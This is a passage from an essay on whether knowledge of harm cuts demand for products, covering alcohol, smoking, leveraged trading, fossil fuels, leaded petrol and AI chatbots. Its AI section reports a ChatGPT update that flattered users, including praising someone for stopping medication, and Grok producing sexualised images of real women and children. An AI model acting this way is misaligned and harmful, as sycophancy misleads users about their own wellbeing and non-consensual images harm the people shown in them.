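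The health risk of light drinking is also small enough that an informed person might accept it. The Surgeon General's 2025 figures put a woman's lifetime chance of getting a cancer linked to alcohol at 16.5% if she has less than one drink a week and 19% if she has one drink a day. Some women would accept the extra 2.5 percentage points of risk to keep drinking wine, so continued sales to them are not evidence of ignorance or addiction.

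Smokers enjoy cigarettes too, but far more smokers than drinkers wish they had never started. Sales of wine to drink with friends are therefore better evidence of benefit than sales of cigarettes, and alcohol sales to the heaviest drinkers are much weaker evidence than sales to other drinkers.

### Whether knowledge alone cuts sales

Doctors provide the best evidence that knowledge can reduce smoking without taxes or bans. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, although they paid the same prices and saw the same advertisements as everyone else. Smoking among the public hardly changed over those years. Doctors had better reason to believe the research, and by 1954 most Massachusetts doctors who smoked thought that heavy smoking might lead to lung cancer.

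Even so, over fifteen years, half of the doctors who smoked in 1949 would have had to quit, or retire and be replaced by younger non-smokers. Some had seen patients die of lung cancer, which most people had not. In a survey of Oregon doctors, those who quit before 1964 were more likely to cite physical symptoms as their reason, while those who quit later more often cited the evidence against smoking.

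For the wider public, much of the effect of knowing that smoking is harmful came through politics. In the early 1960s, the cabinet secretary responsible for health said that it wasn't the federal government's role to tell citizens to stop smoking, and officials mostly tried to inform people. In 1965 Congress required packs to carry a warning, but only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law stopped the Federal Trade Commission from regulating cigarette advertising for four years. Higher taxes, smoke-free laws and large lawsuits came later, when most voters and jurors believed that smoking kills. The effects of information and price therefore can't simply be added up, because few of the tax rises might have happened without the information.

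The evidence on alcohol suggests that worry about drinking leads more people to cut back than to stop. In Gallup's 2025 survey, adults who thought moderate drinking was unhealthy were as likely as others to drink, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *US alcohol consumption hits record low*. But fewer of them had drunk in the past week, and those who had drunk reported fewer drinks. People who already drink little may also find it easier to believe that drinking is bad for them.

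A Canadian experiment tested the effect of information more directly. In November 2017, researchers put bright labels on bottles and cans in the main government liquor store in Whitehorse, Yukon, including one warning that alcohol can cause cancer. Alcohol industry groups objected, and the government halted the project after about a month. The project later resumed with labels about drinking guidelines and standard drink sizes, but without the cancer warning. Sales of labelled products fell by about 7% compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected. The cancer label was on the shelves too briefly to tell how much of that fall it caused.

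## Leveraged financial products and fossil fuels

The cancer warning on alcohol in Yukon lasted only about a month. The effect of a blunt warning is easier to see in Europe, where sellers of leveraged trading products have had to tell customers since 2018 how many of them lose money. Fossil fuels are different because most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

Leverage means taking a position larger than the money one puts down. A trader who puts down €100 at 30:1 leverage controls €3,000 of, say, US dollars. If the dollar rises or falls by 1%, the trader gains or loses €30, which is 30% of the money they put down. Many small traders get leverage through a contract for difference, or CFD, in which a trader and a firm agree to settle the change in an asset's price between the opening and closing of the contract, without the trader ever owning the asset.

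### Warnings and caps on leverage

Regulators across the European Union found that 74–89% of retail accounts trading contracts for difference (CFDs) typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018). Some firms offered leverage of 500:1, at which a 0.2% price move against the customer wipes out the deposit.

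From August 2018, ESMA capped leverage at 30:1 for major currencies, 5:1 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. It banned firms from offering bonuses for trading and prevented customers from losing more than the money in their trading account. Each firm had to state in its advertising the percentage of its retail accounts that had lost money over the previous 12 months. ESMA banned the sale of most binary options to retail customers. Binary options pay a fixed sum if a price ends up on the right side of a set level, and usually nothing otherwise.

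The ban ended the authorised retail market in binary options, but people kept buying CFDs. ESMA (2020) reported fewer CFD accounts than a year earlier, less trading, and much lower average costs for customers. The share of accounts making a profit stayed about the same. The caps limit how much customers lose when they are wrong about prices, and they lower fees, which tend to grow with the size of the position. They don't help anyone predict prices, so the steady share of profitable accounts doesn't mean the caps failed. The warnings and the caps began together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall in trading the warnings caused.

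Some traders got around the caps. More customers asked for professional status, which removes the protections, and ESMA complained in 2019 that some firms were advertising accounts outside the EU. Other traders took more risk within the rules. *The leverage substitution* (Pelster, 2022) compared customers of one trading platform who came under the caps with customers who did not. Those under the caps moved into shares that were about 7% more volatile and traded cryptocurrencies more often.

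This undid only a small part of the reduction in risk. The volatility of a position is the volatility of the asset multiplied by the leverage. Suppose a trader had used the platform's old maximum of 10:1 on a share that typically moved 2% a day, then switched to 5:1 on one that was 7% more volatile:

- Before: 10 × 2% = 20% of the deposit
- After: 5 × 2.14% = 10.7% of the deposit

Pelster found that returns improved on average, but not among the people who had previously used the most leverage. These people were also the most eager to move into riskier assets.

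The United States capped leverage on retail currency trading in 2010. Heimer and Simsek (2018), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, estimate that the cap cut trading volume by 23% and reduced the losses of high-leverage traders by 40%. The gap between brokers' buying and selling prices, which is part of what traders pay, didn't change relative to other markets, so the cap doesn't seem to have made trading more expensive for those who remained.

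Heimer and Simsek also explain why the traders' own expectations are a poor guide to their welfare. Suppose one person bets $100 that the euro will rise and another bets $100 that it will fall, and each pays a broker $2. Both think the trade is worth making because both expect to win. But whoever is right, together they end up $4 poorer. A welfare measure based on revealed preference would count both as better off, even though at least one of them must lose money.

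Australia capped leverage on contracts for difference (CFDs) in March 2021. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission's *Risky business* (2026) reports that the number of clients trading in an average quarter fell by 76%, from about 515,000 in the year before the cap to 119,300 in the year to June 2024. The number fell partly because foreign clients left. Among the retail clients who traded that year, 68% still lost money; 5 percentage points of that 68% were clients who would have come out ahead without fees.

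### A fund that falls when its index doesn't

Leverage can also cause losses that a buyer wouldn't expect even after guessing the market correctly. Some funds promise to triple the daily movement of a share index, and reset their leverage every day to do so. Suppose the index starts at 100, rises 10% one day and falls 9.09% the next:

- Index: 100 × 1.10 × 0.9091 = 100
- Fund: 100 × 1.30 × 0.7273 = 94.55

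The index is back where it began, but the fund has lost about 5.5%, even though it met its daily target exactly on both days. The loss arises because the 27.27% fall applied to a higher value than the 30% rise did.

If the index rises by a fraction *r* and then falls back to its starting point, the fund loses 6*r*²/(1 + *r*) of its value. For a rise of 1%, the loss is only about 0.06%, but the effect grows with volatility. The effect can also work in the buyer's favour. If the index rises by 10% two days running, it gains 21% and the fund gains 69%, more than three times as much.

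The same thing happens over longer periods. The Nasdaq-100 index of large American companies fell by a third in 2022 but recovered in 2023, ending the two years slightly higher. ProShares UltraPro QQQ, a popular fund that triples the index's daily moves, lost more than a third of its value over the same two years. People who bought the fund at its 2010 launch and held on have still made many times their money, because the index has risen so much. An investor who sees only those long-run returns could easily underestimate how much a volatile market can cost them.

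### The warning at every login

The best evidence on what happens when traders can't avoid a warning comes from India. Individuals there mostly trade options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell something at a set price by a certain date. The buyer pays a small sum, called a premium, and loses all of it if the price doesn't move far enough, but a large move can return many times the premium.

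In January 2023, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) reported that nine in ten individual traders in futures and options lost money. From July 2023, SEBI made brokers show customers that figure. The National Stock Exchange, one of the country's main stock exchanges, told brokers in its notice *Risk disclosure with respect to trading by individual traders* to display the warning every time a customer logged in, rather than once a day.

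The number of people trading each year kept rising until the year to March 2025, as figures in Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, show:

| Year to March | Individual traders | First-time traders | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.7 million | 3.0 million | |
| 2024 | 9.6 million | 4.3 million | Warning from July 2023 |
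| 2025 | 10.6 million | 3.4 million | Higher tax and tighter rules from late 2024 |
| 2026 | 8.8 million | 2.1 million | |

The warning didn't stop the boom, though it may have put some people off. Share prices were rising and trading apps were spreading, so numbers might otherwise have grown even faster. The number of traders in a single quarter peaked at 6.85 million in April–June 2024, about a year after the warning began. It slipped to 6.75 million in the next quarter, then fell to about 5 million by early 2025. In between, the government had raised the tax on trades, and SEBI had restricted weekly options and raised the minimum contract size. Patankar and Rath, who work at SEBI, don't claim that these measures caused the fall, because it had begun before them.

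In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individual traders lost money, down from 90.9% the year before. Their combined net loss fell 18% to about ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion). The average loss per trader rose slightly, to ₹117,000, probably because many of those who left had traded very little. According to Business Standard's *A losing proposition* (2026), the number of traders with an annual turnover below ₹10,000 fell by 37%.

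Average daily turnover in index options dropped by 17% after the new rules, but by March 2026 it was 87% higher than when they took effect. Individuals account for only about 38% of that turnover, so some of the recovery came from professional firms.

### Why people keep trading at a loss

Traders get feedback much faster than smokers do. Their losses appear on a screen in rupees, often on the same day, so they should find it easier to learn from them. But the results depend so much on chance that a losing trader regularly gets some encouragement. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), which reprints SEBI's press release, individuals made a loss in about 85% of the quarters in which they traded. If every quarter carried that same risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one profitable quarter in a year would be

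1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

So nearly half of all traders would have at least one winning quarter a year to remember, even if none of them had any skill. Typical gains are also smaller than typical losses. *The minds inside a derivatives account* (NISM, 2026), by the dean of India's National Institute of Securities Markets, gives a median gain of ₹4,366 in a winning quarter and a median loss of ₹10,525 in a losing one. A trader with one typical winning quarter and three typical losing quarters would lose about ₹27,000 over the year.

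The dean, Rachana Baid, thinks traders credit their gains to skill and blame their losses on bad luck, although she concedes that no dataset shows this directly. She also thinks the warning fails because each trader assumes that the nine in ten are other people. Smokers are similarly optimistic about their own risk. RIA Intel's *The Least Informed Investors Turn to Margin the Most* describes an American study which found that people who knew little about investing but were confident in their knowledge were more likely to borrow to invest.

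Among traders who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88% kept trading, the same share as among those who had gained more than ₹1 million. More than 95% of the big losers who continued lost money again. Traders whose gains or losses were below ₹100,000 were much more likely to stop. Baid suggests that big losers stay to recover their losses. They may also be people who trade heavily whatever their results, which would explain why big winners were just as likely to continue.

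Between 28% and 40% of traders active in one quarter don't trade in the next, but it isn't clear that losses drive them away. Of those who stop, 86–89% had just made a loss, which is only slightly higher than the 85% of all traders' quarters that end in a loss.

The market can still keep going if enough new customers arrive. In the year to March 2024, 45% of India's individual traders were new. In Australia, two-thirds of the retail clients who placed their first CFD trade in the third quarter of 2023 had stopped by the middle of 2024. A firm that loses customers this quickly can keep its sales steady by advertising, even if most customers eventually learn that the product is bad for them. ASIC found that 74% of new clients who came through paid online advertising lost money, compared with 65% of those from referrals.

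Some sellers also have reason to prefer customers who lose money. When a CFD firm takes the other side of a customer's trade and doesn't hedge, it gains whatever the customer loses. The regulator ASIC says in *Federal Court orders record $300 million penalties* (2026) that two firms, EuropeFX and TradeFred, profited from their customers' losses in up to 95–99% of cases, while their staff reassured customers that the product suited them.

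### Paying for excitement or insurance

A defender of these markets can reply that losing money doesn't prove harm. People pay for cinema tickets without considering the price a loss, and some traders may likewise enjoy the suspense and consider it worth the cost.

That's plausible for many of the smaller losers. About 23% of Indian traders account for nearly 90% of the losses. Patankar and Rath's averages imply that the remaining losers lost roughly ₹20,000 each in the year to March 2026, a little over $200, which some people would happily spend on a hobby. It's less convincing for the largest losers. Traders who lost more than ₹10 million in derivatives held a median of about ₹138 in shares, which is less than $2.

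Others trade to hedge, which means protecting themselves against losses on what they already own. Someone who owns ₹50 million of shares might buy options that pay out if the market crashes. In most years the options expire worthless and SEBI's figures count them as losses, but the owner has still had the protection they paid for, as with home insurance. This applies to only a minority of traders, because most have few or no shares to protect. At the end of March 2026, 35% of the individuals who had traded over the previous two years owned no shares or share funds, and 78% owned less than ₹100,000 worth.

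Better information could still help if it showed traders their own results instead of results for traders in general. Baid proposes showing customers their total profit or loss, as a percentage of their capital, at every login, and wants SEBI to test this in randomized trials. If customers who saw this figure traded less, then not knowing their losses would be part of why they trade so much.

### Fossil fuels

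Buyers of coal, oil and gas get benefits that few people would give up. Petrol takes them to work and gas heats their homes. Synthetic fertiliser, made mostly from natural gas, helps feed around half the world's population. A family that switches from wood to bottled gas for cooking also breathes much cleaner air, so a fossil fuel can improve its buyer's health.

Most of the damage falls on others. Burning a US gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne at $190, so a gallon does about

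0.0089 × $190 ≈ $1.69

of harm to the climate. At $51 a tonne, the figure the government had been using, it would be about 45 cents. The estimates differ mainly in how much weight they give to future generations and how badly they expect warming to hurt. At the higher figure, a driver who burns 500 gallons a year does about $845 of damage. If that fell equally on everyone alive, the driver's own share would be about a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

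Air pollution from fossil fuels does its damage sooner and nearer to where the fuel is burned. A 2023 study by Jos Lelieveld and colleagues attributed about 5.1 million deaths a year to this pollution. In 2021, Erin McDuffie and colleagues had estimated about one million, partly because they assumed a different relation between air pollution and death. Drivers and people who heat with coal breathe some of the pollution themselves, so a small part of the harm falls on buyers.

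None of this shows that the world would have been better off without fossil fuels. At $190 a tonne, a year's emissions do around $7 trillion of damage, or about 6% of the world's annual output, and an economy that suddenly lost its coal, oil and gas would lose far more. But a product can be worth having overall even if people buy too much of it. For example, if a coal plant's power costs a little less than solar power, using solar instead would avoid almost all of the plant's harm at a small extra cost.

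### What producers knew and what the public believes

Oil companies understood the danger of global warming early. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared projections made by scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they implied warming of 0.2°C a decade, close to what happened. Yet in 2000, ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". The company denies that it misled the public.

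However, its scientists published many of their results, and university and government scientists reached similar conclusions. A driver in 1990 could have read about global warming in any serious newspaper. The industry's campaign probably did more to delay laws and taxes than to persuade drivers that petrol was harmless, though no one can say how many years of delay it caused.

Most people now accept that global warming is a problem. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight it. Respondents thought only 43% of their compatriots would do the same. In the United States, where opinion is more divided, about six in ten adults told researchers at Yale in 2025 that humans are causing most of the warming.

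Fossil fuel consumption has still kept rising. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world used a record 8.85 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, and about 104 million barrels of oil a day. The Global Carbon Project put carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels that year at 38.1 billion tonnes, also a record and about two-thirds more than in 1990. Much of that growth came from countries such as China and India, where hundreds of millions of people could afford electricity and cars for the first time. Emissions in Europe and the United States have fallen.

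People who say they would pay to limit warming don't always vote to do so. In 2016, voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%. In 2024, 62% voted to keep a scheme that makes large polluters buy permits. Voters may object more to a visible tax than to a similar cost included in the price of petrol.

### Leaded petrol

Buyers couldn't see the harm from lead in petrol, but regulators could remove it. In the early 1920s, chemists at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and from 1923 filling stations sold petrol containing it under the name "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead". Drivers could hear the improvement, but they couldn't see the lead in the exhaust or tell that it was lowering the intelligence of children, including their own, who lived near the road.

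An early sign of danger came in 1924, when five workers died after making the lead compound used in petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. But in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for more research. Leaded petrol remained the normal fuel for about fifty years.

From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Owners were warned that the wrong fuel would damage the car, and they could buy labelled unleaded petrol at the same filling stations that sold leaded. But leaded petrol, still on sale for older cars, was a few cents cheaper per gallon. By the early 1980s, government inspectors found that more than a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded were running on leaded.

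Regulation worked much better. The government cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% between 1985 and 1986, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Manufacturers also stopped using lead to seal food cans in those years, but the reduction of lead in petrol was the main cause of the fall. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

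Americans wanted cars that ran smoothly, and they kept buying petrol when refiners found ways to provide that without lead. Fifty years of leaded petrol sales therefore showed that people valued the fuel, but not whether they would have accepted the lead. Carbon dioxide is harder to remove because it comes from burning the fuel itself.

### Knowing about a harm and acting on it

Leveraged products still sell despite risk warnings, and fossil fuels still sell even though public beliefs about the climate are broadly accurate. The reasons are different, because options traders who believe the warnings have a selfish reason to stop, whereas the only reason climate science gives drivers is a moral one.

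More persuasive warnings could therefore help traders, but they would do little to change what drivers buy, except by making drivers more willing to vote for taxes and rules. Such measures can change what people buy even if they aren't trying to protect the climate. Norway, a major oil exporter, taxed petrol cars heavily for years while exempting electric cars from most of those taxes. In 2025, about 96% of new cars sold there were electric.

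## What happened to AI products after their harms were reported

In the best experiment on whether warnings reduce demand for AI, a warning made parents more pessimistic about AI but did not reduce what they would pay for a teenager's subscription. These parents care a great deal whether AI harms the child, so if warnings can reduce demand for AI, they ought to do so here.

### Parents who would ban what they buy

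In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of 13- to 18-year-olds how much they valued a $60, three-month Claude subscription for their child's schoolwork. All the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A random half also read that high-school students who had learned with GPT later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it, a result from Bastani's trial in Turkey.

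Parents who read the warning went from expecting AI to improve students' thinking skills slightly to expecting it to damage them, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the other parents. Among those who read it, 57% would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who didn't. But their average willingness to pay was only 36 cents lower than the other parents' average of about $23. If the warning had no effect, a gap at least that big would occur by chance about three times in four (p = 0.747). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, so a drop of more than about 11% is unlikely.

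Other teenagers' use of AI mattered far more. Parents' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers in their state who used AI. An increase from 20% to 80% therefore raised it by about $11, or more than 60%.

As in *PRISM-X*, the payment rules gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. The researchers picked one parent in 100 and drew a random cash bonus for each. If the parent had valued the subscription at more than the bonus, they got the subscription. Otherwise, they got the cash. But nobody had to spend their own money, and people may give up prize money more readily than money they have earned.

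Each parent gave four amounts, for states where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and the researchers promised to apply the one closest to the actual share. More than 70% of teenagers used AI in almost every region, so the answers for 20% were very unlikely to be applied, though parents didn't know this when they answered.

### Does fear of falling behind explain it?

Bursztyn and colleagues think these parents are in a rat race, a kind of collective trap. Suppose a parent thinks that going without AI while classmates use it would do $100 of harm to their child's grades, and that using it would do $60 of harm to the child's skills. That parent would pay up to $40 for a subscription, but would rather nobody had AI, because the child would then suffer neither loss.

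Suppose a warning convinces this parent that the harm to skills is $75. They should then be willing to pay $25, which is $15 less than before but still enough for a $20 subscription. Fear of falling behind can therefore explain why worried parents keep buying, but not why the warning barely changed the average amount parents would pay. The paper's model allows for an offsetting effect, because a child's own skills may be worth less when other children have lost theirs, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly. It seems more likely that many parents believed the finding about students in general without applying it to their own child, much as smokers do with lung cancer.

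A second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada, gives more reason to think that warnings have some effect. It left out the message about AI's benefits, and this time the warning cut willingness to pay by $4.22, or about 19%. The reduction was about $2 when parents imagined that 20% of teenagers used AI and about $6 when they imagined that 80% did. This is the opposite of what would be expected if fear of falling behind made parents disregard the warning.

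The 2026 *PNAS* version of *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, says that risk information has little effect on demand. This is right for the main experiment but too strong for the second. The main experiment is more realistic because parents outside an experiment hear about AI's benefits from advertisements, schools and their own children.

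The team also tested whether parents were treating popularity as a sign of quality. They told 674 American parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI. Parents who heard the higher figure rated Claude only 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. They were about as likely as the other parents to want a ban, and they didn't rate knowledge of AI as significantly more important for their child's future. These results are evidence against the idea that parents took popularity as a sign of quality. They are weaker evidence that parents felt pressured. When the researchers asked parents why they allowed something they would like to ban, only about 20% mentioned keeping up with others, though that was the most common type of answer.

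The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and about half of those who answered a question about how the payment worked got it wrong and were excluded. Almost 95% of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI, so most parents were deciding what they would pay for an upgrade from a free chatbot. A parent alarmed by the warning might have set stricter rules at home and still wanted the better version. The researchers also measured demand immediately after parents read the short warning, whereas smokers took decades to respond to warnings about cigarettes.

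### Five episodes

Outside experiments, people learn about harm from the news, and researchers mostly have to rely on figures for total use. The table covers five widely reported episodes. The ChatGPT figures are OpenAI's own, taken from Willison (2025), The Keyword, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) and CTV News (2026). The figures for Grok, xAI's chatbot, come from the research firm Apptopia via Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026).

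| Episode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users, April 2025 | 500 million weekly users (end of March) | 700 million (early August) |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | 700 million weekly users (early August) | 800 million (October) |
| Families sue Character.AI, from October 2024 | About 20 million monthly users (2024) | About 20 million (autumn 2025) |
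| Grok makes sexualised images of real people, from December 2025 | 14% of the US market (December) | 17.8% (January) |
| Users boycott ChatGPT over a military contract, from February 2026 | 900 million weekly users (27 February) | More than 1 billion active users (July) |

None of the products lost users overall, but the details of each episode affect what that means.

### Flattery and the loss of GPT-4o

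On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. Within days, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was too agreeable. The company later admitted that some of its testers had found the model slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial seemed to like it.

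ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 11 million a week between the end of March and early August. If a million people had left over the flattering version, that growth would have replaced them within a day. Most users also had little reason to leave, because that version was gone almost as soon as they heard about it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which gave sycophantic answers less than half as often in OpenAI's own tests. Many users were angry about losing the more flattering model, despite the harm it might do, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

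Users who preferred GPT-4o were probably a small minority. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying customers could choose it, and they had to select it manually. But two weeks later ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, 100 million more than in October, so OpenAI evidently removed a flattering model without losing many customers.

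### Teenagers on Character.AI

In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued later. The company's user numbers stayed at around 20 million a month over the following year, while ChatGPT's audience more than doubled over roughly the same period, so Character.AI's share of the market fell a lot. The lawsuits and the founders' departure for Google in August 2024 may each have contributed.

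Character.AI also made its product safer for teenagers, for example by telling them how long they had been using it. Dataconomy reports that use by under-18s fell noticeably after these changes. Some teenagers may have found the safer version duller, and others may have lied about their age to avoid it.

*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then cut off their access starting on 25 November. *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) reports that the site was getting about 184 million visits a month at the time. The company had said that fewer than a tenth of its users were minors, so if users were honest about their age, it was giving up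 a fairly small part of its audience.

Character.AI shut teenagers out, and their complaints suggest that many would have stayed if the company had let them. Any fall in visits after November would therefore be weak evidence of whether customers respond to harm.

### Grok and the people in the pictures

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes girls, to show them in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

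Almost all of this harm fell on people who hadn't asked for the images, and publicity from the scandal may have attracted users to Grok. Sherwood News reports that Grok rose from 44th place in Apple's app store on the day after Christmas to fourth while politicians were calling for its removal. Its share of the US market grew by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month during 2025 and by 3.8 points in January 2026.

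That jump is less certain than it looks. Fortune (2026) also cites Apptopia but puts Grok's share at 15.2%, which would make the January gain look fairly ordinary. AIgazine, using figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb, reports that Grok's monthly users grew by 29% in January to just over 60 million, the fourth straight month of growth. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* adds that AI apps overall had a strong January. Grok might have grown as much or more without the scandal.

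X first restricted image generation on the social network to paying users, but left the separate Grok app and website largely alone. That made it harder to abuse Grok for free but also gave people who wanted the images a reason to subscribe. X imposed broader limits on the images in mid-January, after several governments objected (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). January's figures cover both the scandal and the first two weeks of the new limits, so they can't show how users responded to either one separately.

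### The boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) says the Pentagon had agreed to similar limits with OpenAI. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

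Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on the Saturday, and one-star reviews by 775%. These increases were from a low base. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means that about four in 1,000 did so. The number of Americans using the app each day was 2% lower than in the previous week. Visits to the website fell by 17%, but Lee seems to compare a Sunday with the Monday before, which may exaggerate the drop because many people use ChatGPT mainly for work.

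Claude gained more visibly than ChatGPT lost. It became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free users had increased by over 60% since the start of the year. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could grow a lot by attracting a small fraction of it. Many of the new users probably kept using ChatGPT too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of fairly tech-savvy people, found that active users had an average of 2.83 chatbots.

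QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that the count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared a post. Even if all 2.5 million had left for good, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon deal. He promised to amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. OpenAI kept the contract, and by December it had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing this with February's figure of 50 million, which left out business customers. Adding the 9 million business users OpenAI reported in February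 gives about 59 million, so subscribers probably grew by around 70% rather than doubling.

### Why people left over a contract but not over flattery

Of the five cases, only the military contract caused a clear exodus, even though flattery harms users more directly. One likely reason is that leaving was easy. A boycotter could do the same work with Claude, whereas someone attached to GPT-4o would have had to give up the thing they liked. The boycott also had a definite start, while users could not name a day when flattery began to harm them. And a well-known competitor had publicly refused what OpenAI accepted.

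Politics probably mattered too. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a radical left company shortly before it lost the contract, so installing Claude was also a way to oppose him. If concern for other people had been enough, Grok should have suffered at least as much, because its victims were easy to identify. Grok's users may have cared less, or may never have used it to make images.

People complain about AI products when they notice the problem themselves. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new chatbots, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release that made sentiment worse. One of the main themes in the posts was a new weekly usage limit, which users notice as soon as they reach it.

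Companies changed their products in four of the five episodes, even though none had visibly lost a large share of its users. They also had to worry about lawsuits, regulators and future customers. Steady use after a scandal doesn't prove that customers accepted the harm, because in some cases the company had already reduced it. The clearest example is the flattering update, which OpenAI withdrew even though users had liked it in testing.

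### Measuring a loss in a growing market

The effect of a scandal is the difference between the number of users a product has afterwards and the number it would have had without the scandal. For ChatGPT, the number without the scandal is very hard to estimate. Its weekly users grew by about 5 million a week between October 2025 and the start of the QuitGPT boycott, and by about 7.5 million a week from then until December 2026. The faster growth could mean that the boycott had no lasting effect, or that better models and new markets hid a loss. At the earlier rate, ChatGPT would have gained 2.5 million users, the number of participants QuitGPT claimed, in about four days.

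Other measures also have problems. ChatGPT's growth had already fallen short of OpenAI's hopes before the boycott began. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that the company had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Market share can fall because a competitor improves, and Gemini was already gaining quickly. User counts are imprecise too, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out.

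Researchers could avoid most of these problems by following individuals. They could recruit regular chatbot users willing to share records of their use and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would receive several credible reports that the chatbot harms its users, and the second would receive reports that it harms other people. The third would receive the same reports as the first, along with free access to an equally capable chatbot without the problem. The fourth would receive unrelated technology news. If 10% of people would normally stop using the chatbot within six months, the study would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect a rise to 13%.

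If people left only when they had a good alternative, the difficulty of switching would explain much of the steady demand. If they cut down for a week and then went back to their old usage, present bias would be a better explanation. If they believed the reports and carried on as before, they might think the product was worth the harm, or they might fear falling behind. Researchers could test for that fear in schools by asking parents in some classes to give up AI subscriptions individually, and parents in other classes to give them up only if most of the class agreed.

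## How far the comparison fits AI products

Cigarettes kept selling after people learned of the harm, and chatbot use has kept growing after scandals, but the same would be true of any product that people found worth its risks. Continued sales therefore aren't enough to support the comparison with tobacco. Some people who compare the two mean that chatbots are addictive, while others mean that lawsuits could restrain the industry.

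In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances hopes that courts will do to AI companies what they did to tobacco companies. Berrien's *Man Vs. Machine* describes Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of pushing a highly addictive product on children while ignoring internal safety warnings.

In *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, Tews (2026) rejects the tobacco comparison for social media. She argues that platforms carry speech, which the US Constitution protects, and have real benefits, such as keeping friends in touch. Their alleged harms are mostly mental, whereas smoking gives people cancer. The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses also lists only one behavioural addiction, gambling.

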